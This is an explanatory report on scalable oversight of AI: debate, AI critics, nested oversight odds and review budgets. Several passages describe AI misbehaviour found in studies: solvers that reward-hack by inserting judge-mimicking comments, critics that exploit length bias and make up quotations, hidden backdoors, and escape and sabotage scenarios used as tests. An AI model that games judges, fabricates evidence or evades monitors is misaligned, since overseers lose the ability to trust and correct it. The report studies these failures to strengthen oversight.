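Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma became significantly worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline fell just short of significance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debates. When only one judge on a panel had the right answer, it gave that answer up 25.8% of the time, but when only one had the wrong answer, it corrected it only 17.7% of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that lies are harder to defend. However, the researchers had instructed the judges beforehand to hold true or false beliefs, and panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

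### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether each solution was right. In the baseline, the first model defended its own solution. In the debate condition, a critic also argued that the solution was right or wrong. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

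| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

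The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the last two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which is especially valuable in training because approving a wrong solution rewards bad work. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less work.

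Before it relies on a critic, the security team could take 200 old changes whose effects it now knows and check whether the critic identifies more of the harmful ones than the team does. It should also check whether its reviewers follow up on the critic's objections.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers who disagree work together, instead of debating, to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. The paper reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. Some of the value of debate may therefore come from narrowing the question, which doesn't require the two sides to compete.

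### Training with debate

Experiments in which the debaters don't learn can't show what happens when training can teach them to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

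In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight separate verdicts. If six favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 points and the critic 0.25.

Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell. The solver learned to add comments written to look like the judge's own, and about 30% of the way through training, around 90% of its solutions contained them. With the critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, and the judge's ability to recognise right answers held roughly steady for much longer.

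At its best, the baseline model solved 72.6% of new problems and the debate model 74.7%. A model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the debate model stayed near its best result. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when a model has passed its peak and training should stop.

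But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers solved this with limits of up to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When they used a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to what it had been with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

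They also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly, so being right was evidently not enough to persuade this judge. In another test, the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Comparisons gave no protection against reward hacking here, though they may be less noisy than separate scores.

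All of this was in mathematics, where every problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it substantially harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when the question is subjective or has no verifiable answer.

### How success falls as the capability gap grows

Engels and colleagues studied how the evaluator's chance of success depends on the capability gap, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the evaluator has rating E_G at some game and the AI it supervises has rating E_H, the evaluator wins with probability

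p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An evaluator rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They estimated how much a higher general rating improves a model's rating in each role of each game. A 400-point gap in general ability can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

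| Game | What the evaluator has to do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume that developers close the gap in the best number of steps. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose the evaluator would be 400 points better at the game than the AI it supervises if both had equal general ability. If the AI is 400 points more capable in general, and each general point adds one point in the game, the advantages cancel and a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps,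 using one model in between, the evaluator has a 200-point advantage at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. Two steps are best in this example, but the process still fails 42% of the time. In all four games, success falls further as the gap grows.

We should not read the figures in the table as forecasts for real systems. A judge who guessed would be right about half the time in a two-sided debate, so debate's lead over the other games may come largely from its rules. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in an answer. The researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to, so the results could understate what a truly hostile system could do. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and in Wargames another model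 decided whether the escape had succeeded. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and multiplied the results, but in a real chain one model could pass a hidden flaw on to the next.

The trends within each game may be more useful. In debate, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges did better. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than evaluators because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker attackers.

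### Better oversight at the same cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris argues that limited human time is a more central problem than a sudden loss of the ability to judge an AI's actions as the capability gap grows. People could understand most individual actions if they spent long enough on them, but an AI takes far too many actions for that. Scalable oversight therefore aims to get better judgements for the same amount of human time.

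If five people on the security team each spend eight hours a day reviewing the agent's 4,000 daily changes, they have 36 seconds for each change. If a critic picks out the 100 most suspicious changes, they have 24 minutes for each of those. The team can then catch only the harmful changes that the critic selects, because nobody reviews the other 3,900. If 40 of the day's changes are harmful and the critic picks out 36 of them, four go through without review.

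Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that nobody would recognise even if a company spent its entire AI budget examining it, but very plausible that people would miss the action in the time they actually have. He grants that this distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, because no budget would be large enough to recognise them.

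A developer should therefore ask how many judgements training requires. Spending 24 minutes on each of 100,000 judgements takes 40,000 hours. If powerful models can learn from only 1,000 judgements, the developer can spend 40 hours on each in the same total time. Shlegeris considers it an open question whether models will be able to learn from so few. Speed also matters, because an agent may have to wait for a review before it can act, and training that continues while the system is in use works less well when judgements arrive late.

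This seems to describe the security team's daily work better than a fixed limit on human understanding does. But it applies less well to consequences that take years to appear. Spending more hours today can help the team understand what a change does, but it won't show which attacks the company will face in three years.

### Use in production

Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using protocols such as debate or amplification in production. A laboratory could still be using them without having said so. The claim also doesn't cover less formal kinds of AI help, some of which their paper describes.

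According to that paper, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews help guard against mistakes and people step in only for exceptions. He places Anthropic at this stage. An OpenAI researcher who writes as "roon" has said that staff have no choice but to ask another copy of the model Astra to read what the first one produced. This procedure resembles using an AI critic, but it lacks the adversarial rewards of debate training and a check that the critic is better than its human evaluator.

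The critic may well be a better reviewer than someone who no longer reads code. But Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when the judge also checked the critics' objections, and such a person may be unable to check them. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same mistakes. These weaknesses matter more when the work under review is alignment research, because its errors can affect later systems.

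*Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and the supervision of individual steps by how well they work for agents in production, partly because open-ended tasks often lack reliable labels to test them on.

Companies could still test the AI help they already use. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others called *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its production oversight systems catch the sabotage. The security team could have an AI plant 50 harmful changes among a week's proposals. If the critic and the reviewers together found 45 of them, the team would know roughly how often they miss sabotage of that kind, but not how often they miss harm that nobody thought to plant.
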